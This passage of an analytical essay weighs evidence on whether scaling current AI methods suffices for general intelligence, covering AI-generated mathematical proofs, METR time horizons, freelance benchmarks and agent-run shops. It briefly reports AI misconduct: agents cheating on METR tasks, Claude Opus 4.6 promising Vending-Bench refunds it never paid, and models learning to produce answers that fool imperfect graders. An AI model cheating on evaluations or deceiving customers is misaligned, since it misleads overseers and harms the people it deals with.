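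But these cases require quick learning in use, and a model could manage that even if its pretraining had been extremely wasteful. The 300,000-to-one ratio of a model's training words to a child's is therefore mainly a problem of cost and supply. It supports the unaffordable-scaling hypothesis if good text runs out. To show that an ingredient is missing, critics need evidence that trained models learn too slowly from the few examples a new situation provides, or that they cannot build on what they learned last month. The evidence for slow learning has weakened over the past year. There is less evidence on whether models can build up experience over months, but so far it supports the critics.

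The ranges below are judgements and allow for the ARC results already counted.

| Quantity | Against the closest missing ingredient | Against the missing-ingredient view as a whole | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data used in pretraining | 0.8 to 1 (efficient acquisition of skills) | 0.9 to 1 | Both sides have long expected models to need far more text than children, and small models learn ordinary grammar fairly well |
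| Experience needed for a new task | 1.2 to 1.8 (efficient acquisition of skills) | 1.05 to 1.2 | Newer models gain more from the same hours of work, but memorised walkthroughs make the Pokémon result almost worthless as evidence |
| Lasting change from experience | 0.5 to 0.8 (continual learning) | 0.8 to 0.95 | Memory systems bring modest gains and often do harm, though newer models use notes better and nobody has run a test lasting months |

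## Original results in mathematics and science

Unlike learning a game or an office job, research means finding answers that nobody knows yet, and some critics expected models trained on human writing to fail at it. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), the psychologists Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik described large language models as imitation engines, which pass on what people have worked out, whereas children learn new things by acting on the world and seeing what happens. They suggested that machines may need more than large amounts of text and images to innovate as a small child does. Häggström (2026) recalls in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that in September 2024 Gary Marcus criticised an OpenAI employee for "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics.

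The common claim that models "can recombine but not discover" is too loose to test, because every proof recombines known facts. A testable version is that models will not settle questions that specialists have tried and failed to answer.

### Ten unpublished problems

In 2025 that version looked fairly safe. A group of mathematicians tried the AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the group, thought an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months.

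First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses questions that its contributors have answered but not yet published, so a model cannot look up the solution. In the first batch, in February 2026, anyone could work on ten problems for a week, and nobody verified how much people had helped the models. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter test, in which the organisers ran four systems themselves, with one attempt at each problem, no human help and a 24-hour limit. Thirty specialists graded the anonymised answers much as they would review journal submissions. Every problem had a human proof of at most eight pages, and the organisers had first confirmed that several weaker models could not solve any of the ten.

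For seven of the ten problems, at least one system gave a passing answer. For two more, at least one answer was potentially repairable with a lot of work, and on the last, in metric geometry, no system made substantial progress. The cheapest system, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, attempted all ten for $117.

The best answer concerned a heat equation with random noise. The three mathematicians who set the problem had needed four or five weeks and expertise from several specialities to solve it. One system solved it by a different route that impressed the referees. Another problem was a variant of a theorem about paper Möbius bands, which Richard Schwartz had proved in a recent paper. Schwartz wrote beforehand that a correct solution unlike his own would leave him "wildly impressed". Three systems solved the problem, all by translating his published proof, and two of them did not cite him.

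A problem in probability had the opposite outcome. The contributors' main insight was that it was connected to a conjecture almost 40 years old, on which other mathematicians had already proved useful results. One system reduced the problem to what was essentially a case of that conjecture, failed to recognise it, and then proved a family of new cases by its own method. This is the reverse of what the slogan predicts, because the system missed the chance to recombine known results but still found something new.

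### The October release

According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an unreleased model produced the 722 papers on 372 open problems that the company published on 6 October. OpenAI said that most results each came from one prompt to one agent, Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) put the average computing cost of a result very roughly between $100 and $1,000. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on about 9% of them. By the company's count, it completely solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%.

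For 42% of the problems, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, so people still have to read the statement, which is usually short. Leech and colleagues counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 that needed repairs within days, which they consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

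An OpenAI model disproved a conjecture in discrete geometry in 2026. A single counterexample can disprove a conjecture, and computers have long been good at searching for counterexamples. But only 78 of the 372 results in the October release were counterexamples. Most of the rest proved general statements, which a search through cases cannot do.

Mathematicians who examined the proofs disagreed about how new the ideas were, partly because they were looking at different proofs. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer called the solutions to two problems "deeply creative". He found a favourite trick of his own, and two papers based on it, in the solutions, though he thought the two problems could not be further apart. Dana Moshkovitz had spent much of her career on the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions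 to many optimisation problems. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that she found OpenAI's proof introduced "a completely new bizarre code".

### Two results about the limits of computation

In November AI systems settled two more old questions. The first, which Leslie Valiant posed in 1979, is whether two classes of formulas, VP and VNP, are equal. A computer evaluates these formulas using only addition and multiplication. VP is roughly the class of formulas that it can evaluate in a manageable number of steps, and VNP includes all of those plus some that seem much harder. The determinant of a square table of numbers is in VP. The permanent, which has the same terms but with all the minus signs changed to plus, is in VNP. If VP and VNP were equal, the permanent would be easy to evaluate too.

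On 23 November Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP. According to Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, an internal version of Claude found the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean, and staff helped improve the presentation. OpenAI released its own proof, also with a Lean version, about four hours later. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps, and that Tom Gur of Cambridge thought the advance went far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques. Two proofs are better evidence than one that the ability is not limited to a single model, but they are not independent evidence, because both companies use similar methods and could build on the same recent results.

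The second question is how fast a computer can multiply two large square tables of numbers. The school method takes about n³ operations for tables with n rows. Decades of work had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, 2026) explains that OpenAI published a method with exponent 9/4 in October and, on 24 November, an AI-generated proof that no faster method exists. Other researchers have since re-proved the 9/4 method, and OpenAI checked the exponent in Lean. For a table with 10,000 rows, n³ is a trillion and n^2.25 is a billion, although large constant factors may cancel the saving in practice.

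This result counts particularly against the view that models only relay human knowledge, because much of the expert opinion in the training data favored a different answer. Aaronson gives a similar example from the October release, a quantum computing problem that he and a colleague posed in 2007. The answer was the opposite of what most specialists expected.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow, and a standard formula estimates how many there are below x. The zeros of the Riemann zeta function determine how far the true count can differ from that estimate. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from some trivial exceptions, these zeros all lie on the line where the real part equals 1/2. If he was right, the error is at most roughly the square root of x.

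Progress came in three steps over about three months. In August an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but raised the proportion of zeros known to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Anthropic. In October OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. When estimating how many primes lie below 10¹⁶, this limits the error to roughly 10¹⁴, compared with 10⁸ under the full hypothesis. The proof connected existing concepts, although mathematicians had expected even this weaker result to need new ones. Alexander Dunn, whose work the proof drew on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

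Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

Alpöge directed the work far more closely than anyone directed the October results. In his own account, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he was trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to a setting where they might work for the real problem. An older proof of a related theorem counts certain points with multiplicity, meaning that a point can count many times, but this has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers.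 Building on the ideas from the simplified setting, Alpöge and Claude examined chains of theta lifts, which carry functions from one kind of symmetry to another. Each lift would mimic multiplicity, and Claude suggested using a chain of √X lifts for a sum of length X. Alpöge says that tens of such suggestions left him in awe and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is therefore the greatest of these results, but the proof of VP ≠ VNP is better evidence about what a model can do alone. People seem to have contributed little to the second proof beyond choosing the problem and editing the paper.

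### Physics, codes and a disputed enzyme

In physics, Chandra and colleagues (2026) report in *TheoPhysEval* that GPT-6 Astra reached the right final answer on 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations, at an average cost of less than $3 each. A world expert would need up to about a day for a typical one. The graders first marked several of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions. The problems were already well defined, so the test didn't measure whether Astra can choose which calculations to do.

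In cryptography, Anthropic reported in July that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a method of signing digital documents and a candidate for an American standard. Specialists had examined HAWK for two years. The attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, and effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). The withdrawal is unusually persuasive evidence that the attack works, because the designers had every reason to look for a flaw in it.

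A claimed discovery in biology is harder to interpret. Anthropic announced in September that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, which biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and he thought it more likely that people had played a larger part in guiding the search than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told *The New York Times* that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot read them.

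Even an unresolved doubt about whether the agents had a strong hint makes the discovery much weaker evidence, because agents with such a hint would probably make it whether or not current methods can reach general intelligence. The suspicion that developers practised for ARC-AGI-3 weakens the evidence from that benchmark in the same way.

A similar dispute arose in September over OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted hours earlier about related progress with Alpöge. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported rumours about where OpenAI's proof had come from and said the company denied all the allegations. OpenAI checked the proof in Lean, which settles whether the theorem is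 true but not who had the ideas. Complete, dated logs of what the model received and wrote would help establish who did, but OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its October results.

### What automatic checking does

The main objection to drawing wider conclusions from these results is that they come from fields where a developer can check answers easily. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that score well. The proof checker Lean rejects wrong proofs, so a model scored by Lean can practise for as long as the developer can pay for it. When a person or another model does the scoring, some bad answers get high scores, and with enough practice the model being trained learns to produce them.

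Checking also helps when the model is in use. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of a thousand. With a perfect checker, 5,000 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one correct proof, and the checker will identify it. If the checker is instead a reviewer who accepts every correct proof but also 1% of the wrong ones, only about one accepted proof in eleven is correct. More attempts will not improve that proportion, so the same model will seem much less capable.

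People who find the recent progress alarming often accept this boundary. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". Yudkowsky adds that the things you can test unfortunately include improvements to AI.

The proofs give the objection some support, because they are strong where a machine can check them and weak elsewhere. First Proof's referees found that the answers were meticulous about routine steps but glossed over the hardest ones, and sometimes cited papers that did not contain the claimed result. Moshkovitz thought the Unique Games paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI's help. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable account of the Riemann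 proof and got more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". However, developers may not have tried hard to train models to explain proofs clearly, and a proof of that size might be hard for anyone to explain.

First Proof also provides some evidence against the objection. Its systems wrote ordinary prose, and only human specialists graded it. Some of what the models had learned from problems with checkable answers was still useful when no program could check the result.

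### Judging ideas and explaining data

Researchers also have to decide which ideas are worth pursuing, often years before anyone can tell whether they chose well. First Proof's organisers consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving theorems, but say they have no concrete proposal for testing it.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested a narrower kind of judgement in *TASTE*. They gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and compared the models' choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test in November for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, and two newer models scored near chance and one below it.

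With only 92 pairs, each score has a standard error of about five percentage points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. A score slightly below 50% need not mean that a model has bad taste. But the gap between 60% and 77% is more than three standard errors, so luck alone probably doesn't explain it. The newer models' lack of improvement is a bigger problem for the view that scaling suffices, because it came during months of great progress in mathematics. However, the labels record which proposals experts preferred, and nobody knows which would have produced the better research.

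In *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, Xie, Long and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could explain data. They took causal mechanisms, such as a catalyst slowing down as molecules block its surface, from 244 scientific papers and used them to generate results for the conditions recorded in unrelated real datasets. An agent studied part of the data and wrote an explanation. A separate model read only that explanation and predicted whether the outcome would rise, fall or stay the same when one condition changed. The table shows how often these predictions were right.

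| Explanation given to the separate model | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| True mechanism with its equations | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| True mechanism in words | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| Best agent (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 64.9% | 50.8% |
| Mechanism from a different task | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| None | 16.7% | 16.8% |

The best agent's explanations were much better than irrelevant ones but well short of the truth. In a smaller trial, giving the agent ready-made summaries of the patterns in the data raised its accuracy by ten points, so part of the difficulty was noticing those patterns.

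The size of the gap is uncertain because Xie and colleagues scored failed runs as though the agent had offered no explanation. Between 11 and 86 of the 300 runs failed, depending on the model and its software. If GPT-5.6 Sol had 86 failures, spread evenly over the tasks, its finished explanations would have scored about 84% on the easy tasks, close to the score for the true explanation put into words, but only 64% on the hard ones. Agents also had only 30 minutes, no people took the test for comparison, and the models were older than GPT-6. Because a computer can score this test, developers could train on tasks like it more easily than on expert judgement of the kind in *TASTE*. A low score may therefore reflect training that developers have not yet done.

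### How far the results should move belief

If the current paradigm cannot produce new knowledge, results on the scale of those in 2026 had a probability of perhaps 0.01 to 0.03, mostly to allow for hidden human contributions. If scaling suffices, 0.3 to 0.5 seems fair, since even enthusiasts did not expect so much so soon. On these estimates, the results favour the view that scaling suffices by a factor of 10 to 50. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik could reply that they were writing about models trained on text and images, and that reinforcement learning with a checker gives a model something like an experiment. That is a good defence of their 2023 argument, but not of the claim about the paradigm as it stood in January 2026, which already included reinforcement learning.

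The factor against the missing-ingredient view as a whole is much smaller, about 1.1 to 1.4. Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton both treat mathematics as a special case, and the proofs provide little evidence about whether a model can improve over months in a job.

The other claim is that models trained in this way cannot generalise beyond domains where answers are easy to check. The theorems, the physics answers and the attack on HAWK have a ratio close to 1 for this claim, because both sides would expect success in those domains. *TASTE* and the test of mechanisms mildly support the claim, while the prose proofs in First Proof are mild evidence against it. A reasonable range for the combined ratio is 0.5 to 0.9 for scaling-suffices against this claim, and 0.8 to 1 against the missing-ingredient view as a whole. The ratios would be lower if *TASTE* had more than 92 pairs, or if anyone knew which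 of the proposals had led to good research.

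## Long independent work

An employer also wants to know how long a worker can be left alone with a job. METR's time horizon measures this for AI models as the length of task that a model completes half the time. It has grown so steadily that many people treat its chart as the best single record of AI progress. But the measurements come mainly from well-defined software tasks, and models have usually done worse on messier work.

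### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method, and METR has since enlarged the set of tasks to 228. The easiest tasks, such as recalling a point of programming syntax, take a person a few seconds. A harder one, speeding up a program for testing stock trades by writing custom code for graphics chips, takes about eight hours. A scoring program marks each answer right or wrong.

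METR hires professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, usually with about four attempts per task. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid measurement for 29% of tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Models then attempt the same tasks, typically six times each, and METR's staff check suspicious successes for cheating.

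The last step is to fit a curve to the results. If p is the chance that a model completes a task of length t, METR's standard formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where α reflects the model's ability and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β).

In an invented example, a model makes 60 attempts at tasks of each of five lengths:

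| Task length | Successes out of 60 | Observed rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 47 | 78% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 41 | 68% | 67% |
| 4 hours | 30 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 21 | 35% | 33% |
| 16 hours | 11 | 18% | 20% |

On the best-fitting curve, the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, from 4 to 1 at one hour to 1 to 4 at 16 hours. The model's two time horizons are the task lengths at which its chance of success is 50% (four hours) and 80% (one hour). These horizons measure task difficulty, and the model may need far less time to finish. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

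### From two seconds to 16 hours

The table combines figures from Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
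| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (95% interval: 5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | At least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) |

From first to last, the horizon grew 28,800-fold, or nearly 15 doublings. Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2024, but models released since 2024 fit a doubling time of about four months. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on METR's January 2026 update, takes 3.5 months as a middle value, which means growth of about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the old rate.

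The acceleration may be partly an artefact of METR's assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced that line with a flexible curve and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes progress in 2023 and 2024 look faster than it was. But the best models of 2025 had already passed 30 minutes, and the trend for that year alone was, if anything, faster.

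The trend in time horizons is also more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But counting failed human attempts, which METR ignores, raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias both the horizons and the doubling time.

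METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable because only five of its 228 tasks are that long. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed an early estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain, because when METR enlarged its collection for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks.

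More long tasks would help, but they are expensive. Lee calculates that one human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. According to Metavert, cheating also prevented METR from producing a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

### Whose hours?

METR's testers are skilled, but they have never seen the code. A person who works on a project every day knows where things are and why earlier fixes failed. Kwa and colleagues tried some tasks from METR's own codebase and found that hired programmers took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. A task that takes a newcomer 16 hours might take a maintainer between one and three hours.

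This handicap is fair when comparing AI with a new contractor, but it matters much more when asking whether AI can replace an established employee. The maintainers' advantage is largely the knowledge that builds up over months in a job, which Patel says models cannot acquire. METR's test hardly measures the ability to acquire it, because the test compares a model with a person when both are new to the work.

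The tasks are also tidier than most work, with complete instructions, an automatic scorer and a goal that doesn't change partway through. When METR rated tasks for messiness, agents did worse on the messier ones, though their scores on messier and tidier tasks improved at similar rates. In a later METR study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests on 38% of 18 real programming tasks, but none of its solutions could be merged into the project as written, because of problems such as missing documentation or poor test coverage.

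In some fields, how long a task takes people does not predict how hard it is for AI. METR found little correlation between the two on questions about videos, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a study that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Time horizons mean little in these fields, so the lack of a clear trend would not show that progress had stopped.

### Half-lives and higher standards

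Gary Marcus objects that 50% is too low a success rate for most practical purposes. A payroll system that works half the time is useless. Toby Ord offered a simple way to estimate the horizon at higher standards in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose that in every minute of a task, measured in human time, an agent has the same small chance of failing for good. This is the earlier formula for independent errors, with minutes in place of steps:

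p = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon, or half-life. The agent completes a quarter of tasks that are twice as long as h and an eighth of those three times as long. The 80% horizon should be about a third of h, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

*tdko's Shortform* reports that on METR's original tasks, GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those two points determine a logistic curve, which can be extended to estimate GPT-5's horizon at higher success rates.

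| Success rate | Horizon with a constant failure rate | Horizon on the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 95% | 10 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes | 30 seconds |

Ord's model overestimated the task length at which success falls to 80%. It also underestimates success on long tasks. For tasks four times as long as the 50% horizon, it predicts 6% success, while the logistic curve gives 24%. The most likely explanation is that some tasks have much higher failure rates than others of the same length. If each task has its own constant failure rate, success across all tasks falls quickly at first, as the tasks with high rates fail, and then more slowly.

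In METR's data, repeated attempts at the same task often have the same result. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the attempts were independent coin tosses, six attempts at a task would all agree only about 3% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI models, where repeated attempts all agreed on 83% of tasks and the standard statistical model predicted about 60%.

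So a model with a 50% horizon can do some tasks of a given length dependably and others not at all, rather than being unreliable at everything. This weakens Marcus's objection where a manager can tell in advance which tasks the model can do. It also strengthens the suspicion that the model lacks particular skills, since bad luck doesn't explain failing a task every time. But human specialists would show the same pattern if they tried tasks from one another's fields.

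Requiring 99% reliability instead of 50% also seems likely to delay models rather than stop them. Before a model can do with 99% reliability the tasks it now does with 50%, its 50% horizon must grow 70-fold by Ord's formula, or 280-fold by GPT-5's logistic curve. If the horizon doubles every four months, that takes between two years and two years and eight months. This assumes that the curve relating reliability to task length keeps its shape. METR expects it to, because the 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends, but it does not publish a 99% horizon, which would require many more very short tasks and would be sensitive to a few broken ones. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that Opus 4.6 was well above the trend at 50% but still on it at 80%, though noise in the few long tasks may explain that.

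### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR published a replacement for the old chart on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that abilities useful in AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. The new collection adds much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish some that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

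The update also includes tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR to use, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, as reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Sayash Kapoor, who had doubted since 2024 that scaling alone would lead to AGI, was not surprised. A score of zero shows a large gap but not whether it is closing, because a model could improve considerably and still fall short of the standard. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) had described a similar divide inside AI companies. Where progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker at strategic judgement and at anticipating an adversary.

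In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (*Research acceleration*, September 2026). A second OpenAI report, *Research acceleration* (2026), followed in November with more uneven results from the company's own research. Agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks involving the software that runs trained models (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). Programming is supposed to be the models' strength, so the divide between checkable and uncheckable work does not fully explain these results.

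In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that companies' internal data refute METR's time-horizon trend. He converted a general index of AI capability into METR-style horizons and compared them with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. His numbers imply that OpenAI's 80% horizon was about 12 minutes. He also found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of the trend implied, so the gap was widening.

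Two ordinary causes could explain much of the gap. The first is that newcomers take longer than insiders to do the same work. If Astra can do work that takes a newcomer a week, someone 5 to 18 times as fast would need between two and eight hours for it. OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours is close to this, if those are the hours needed by researchers who already know the code.

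The second is that some of the tasks people give an agent are impossible, because the idea was wrong or essential information was missing. Suppose 15% of tasks at every length are impossible. An agent must then complete 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. With GPT-5's curve, the 80% horizon would fall from 25 minutes to under 5, while the 50% horizon would fall only from 137 minutes to 88. Naam discusses impossible tasks among the objections to his argument.

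The gap matters under either explanation. If models lack the knowledge that makes insiders fast, the gap roughly measures the value of learning on the job. A constant share of impossible tasks would explain the slow growth of OpenAI's 80% horizon only if the horizon was already close to the ceiling those tasks impose. Still, four months is a short period, and people tend to give better agents harder work.

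### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index avoids several of these problems by using work that somebody paid for. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects from freelancers in fields such as architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. Each includes the client's brief, the accompanying files and the work the professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the average was about 29 hours and $630. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good.

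In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Many failures were crude, such as corrupt or empty files, or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. According to Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, that model had reached 41.3% by November 2026, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were each at about 21%.

It is possible to compare this progress very roughly with METR's. Treat every project as lasting 11.5 hours, and assume that success falls with length as steeply as it did for GPT-5 on METR's tasks. The scores then correspond to these 50% horizons:

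| Date | Freelance projects | METR's software tasks |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | About 8 minutes (best agent, 2.5%) | 2 hours 17 minutes (GPT-5) |
| Autumn 2026 | About 2¼ hours (GPT-6 Astra, 21%) | About 40 hours (GPT-6 Astra) |
| November 2026 | About 7½ hours (Claude Fable 5.2, 41.3%) | |

In both complete rows, the horizon for software is about 18 times as long as the horizon for freelance work. The ratios match this closely by luck, since a different slope would change both. But the comparison suggests models were improving about as fast at freelance work as at software, from a much lower starting point. Astra did about as well on freelance work as GPT-5 had done on METR's tasks 13 months earlier. Fable 5.2 may have narrowed the gap, depending on how much better than Astra it is at software.

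Part of the rise probably came from better tools for opening, viewing and producing unusual kinds of files. People who think scaling suffices count this as ordinary engineering. A more serious limitation is that each freelance brief is self-contained. Human freelancers are also new to the client and rarely have to remember earlier feedback. The index is therefore good evidence about variety and quality, but weak evidence about continual learning.

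### Agents in charge of a business

Running a business tests an agent on decisions that have consequences months later, which a freelance project does not. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, Andon Labs, 2025) gave agents $500 and a simulated vending machine. The agents had to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee, none of which is hard. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for one human player, but every model had some runs that collapsed. An agent would wrongly decide that a delivery had arrived, then respond in increasingly strange ways for the rest of the run. One agent tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime. The collapses did not coincide with when the model's memory filled up, so a longer memory would not have prevented them.

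A second version simulates a full year. Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make roughly $63,000. Models had therefore become much more consistent over long periods but were still far from good at running the business. Opus 4.6 also made some of its money dishonestly, for example by promising refunds it did not pay.

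Running a shop with real customers was harder. From March to April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a small shop in Anthropic's office, with people from Andon Labs restocking the shelves. It researched suppliers competently, but it sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and ignored an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15. The business lost about a fifth of its $1,000. Later that year, Anthropic gave newer models better records, required them to check costs before quoting a price, and added a second agent as manager. The shop then mostly made money, but staff could still talk the agents into bad ideas. When *The Wall Street Journal* hosted a version of the shop, its journalists persuaded the agent to give away nearly everything, including a PlayStation.

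In the AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit group Sage, several agents with their own computers share a group chat and pursue a common goal. In 2025 the agents raised about $2,000 for charity in their first month and later organised a story reading in a San Francisco park, which 23 people attended. Viewers could advise the agents during the fundraising, so neither result shows what they could have done alone.

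These trials mostly used models that are now at least a year old and had METR horizons of a few hours or less. Whichever view is right, such models were unlikely to be able to run a business for months. The improvement between the shop's two phases is more informative, but it came from both newer models and better procedures. If the procedures caused most of the improvement, people had supplied lessons that a human shopkeeper would have learned from losing money.

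### Does the gap close or stay?

Both views allow for AI systems doing worse on messy work than on tidy work. Under the scaling-suffices view, performance on messy work should improve at about the same rate as on tidy work and reach each level some months later. Under the missing-ingredient view, scores on messy work should level off while scores on tidy tasks approach the maximum, at least where the messy work depends on the missing ability.

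Results on the Remote Labor Index are more consistent with a delay than with a missing ingredient. If the estimate above is roughly right and horizons on the index double every four months, the best score should be about 80% by November 2027. A long stall near 50% would fit a missing ingredient better, unless evaluators disagreed about the remaining projects. OpenAI's 80% horizon, as Naam presents it, is consistent with a gap that stays the same or widens. We can't tell which pattern METR's tests of judgement fit until METR repeats them with later models. The agent-run shops improved, but nobody has published a comparison that separates what the model learned from what people learned as they rewrote its procedures.

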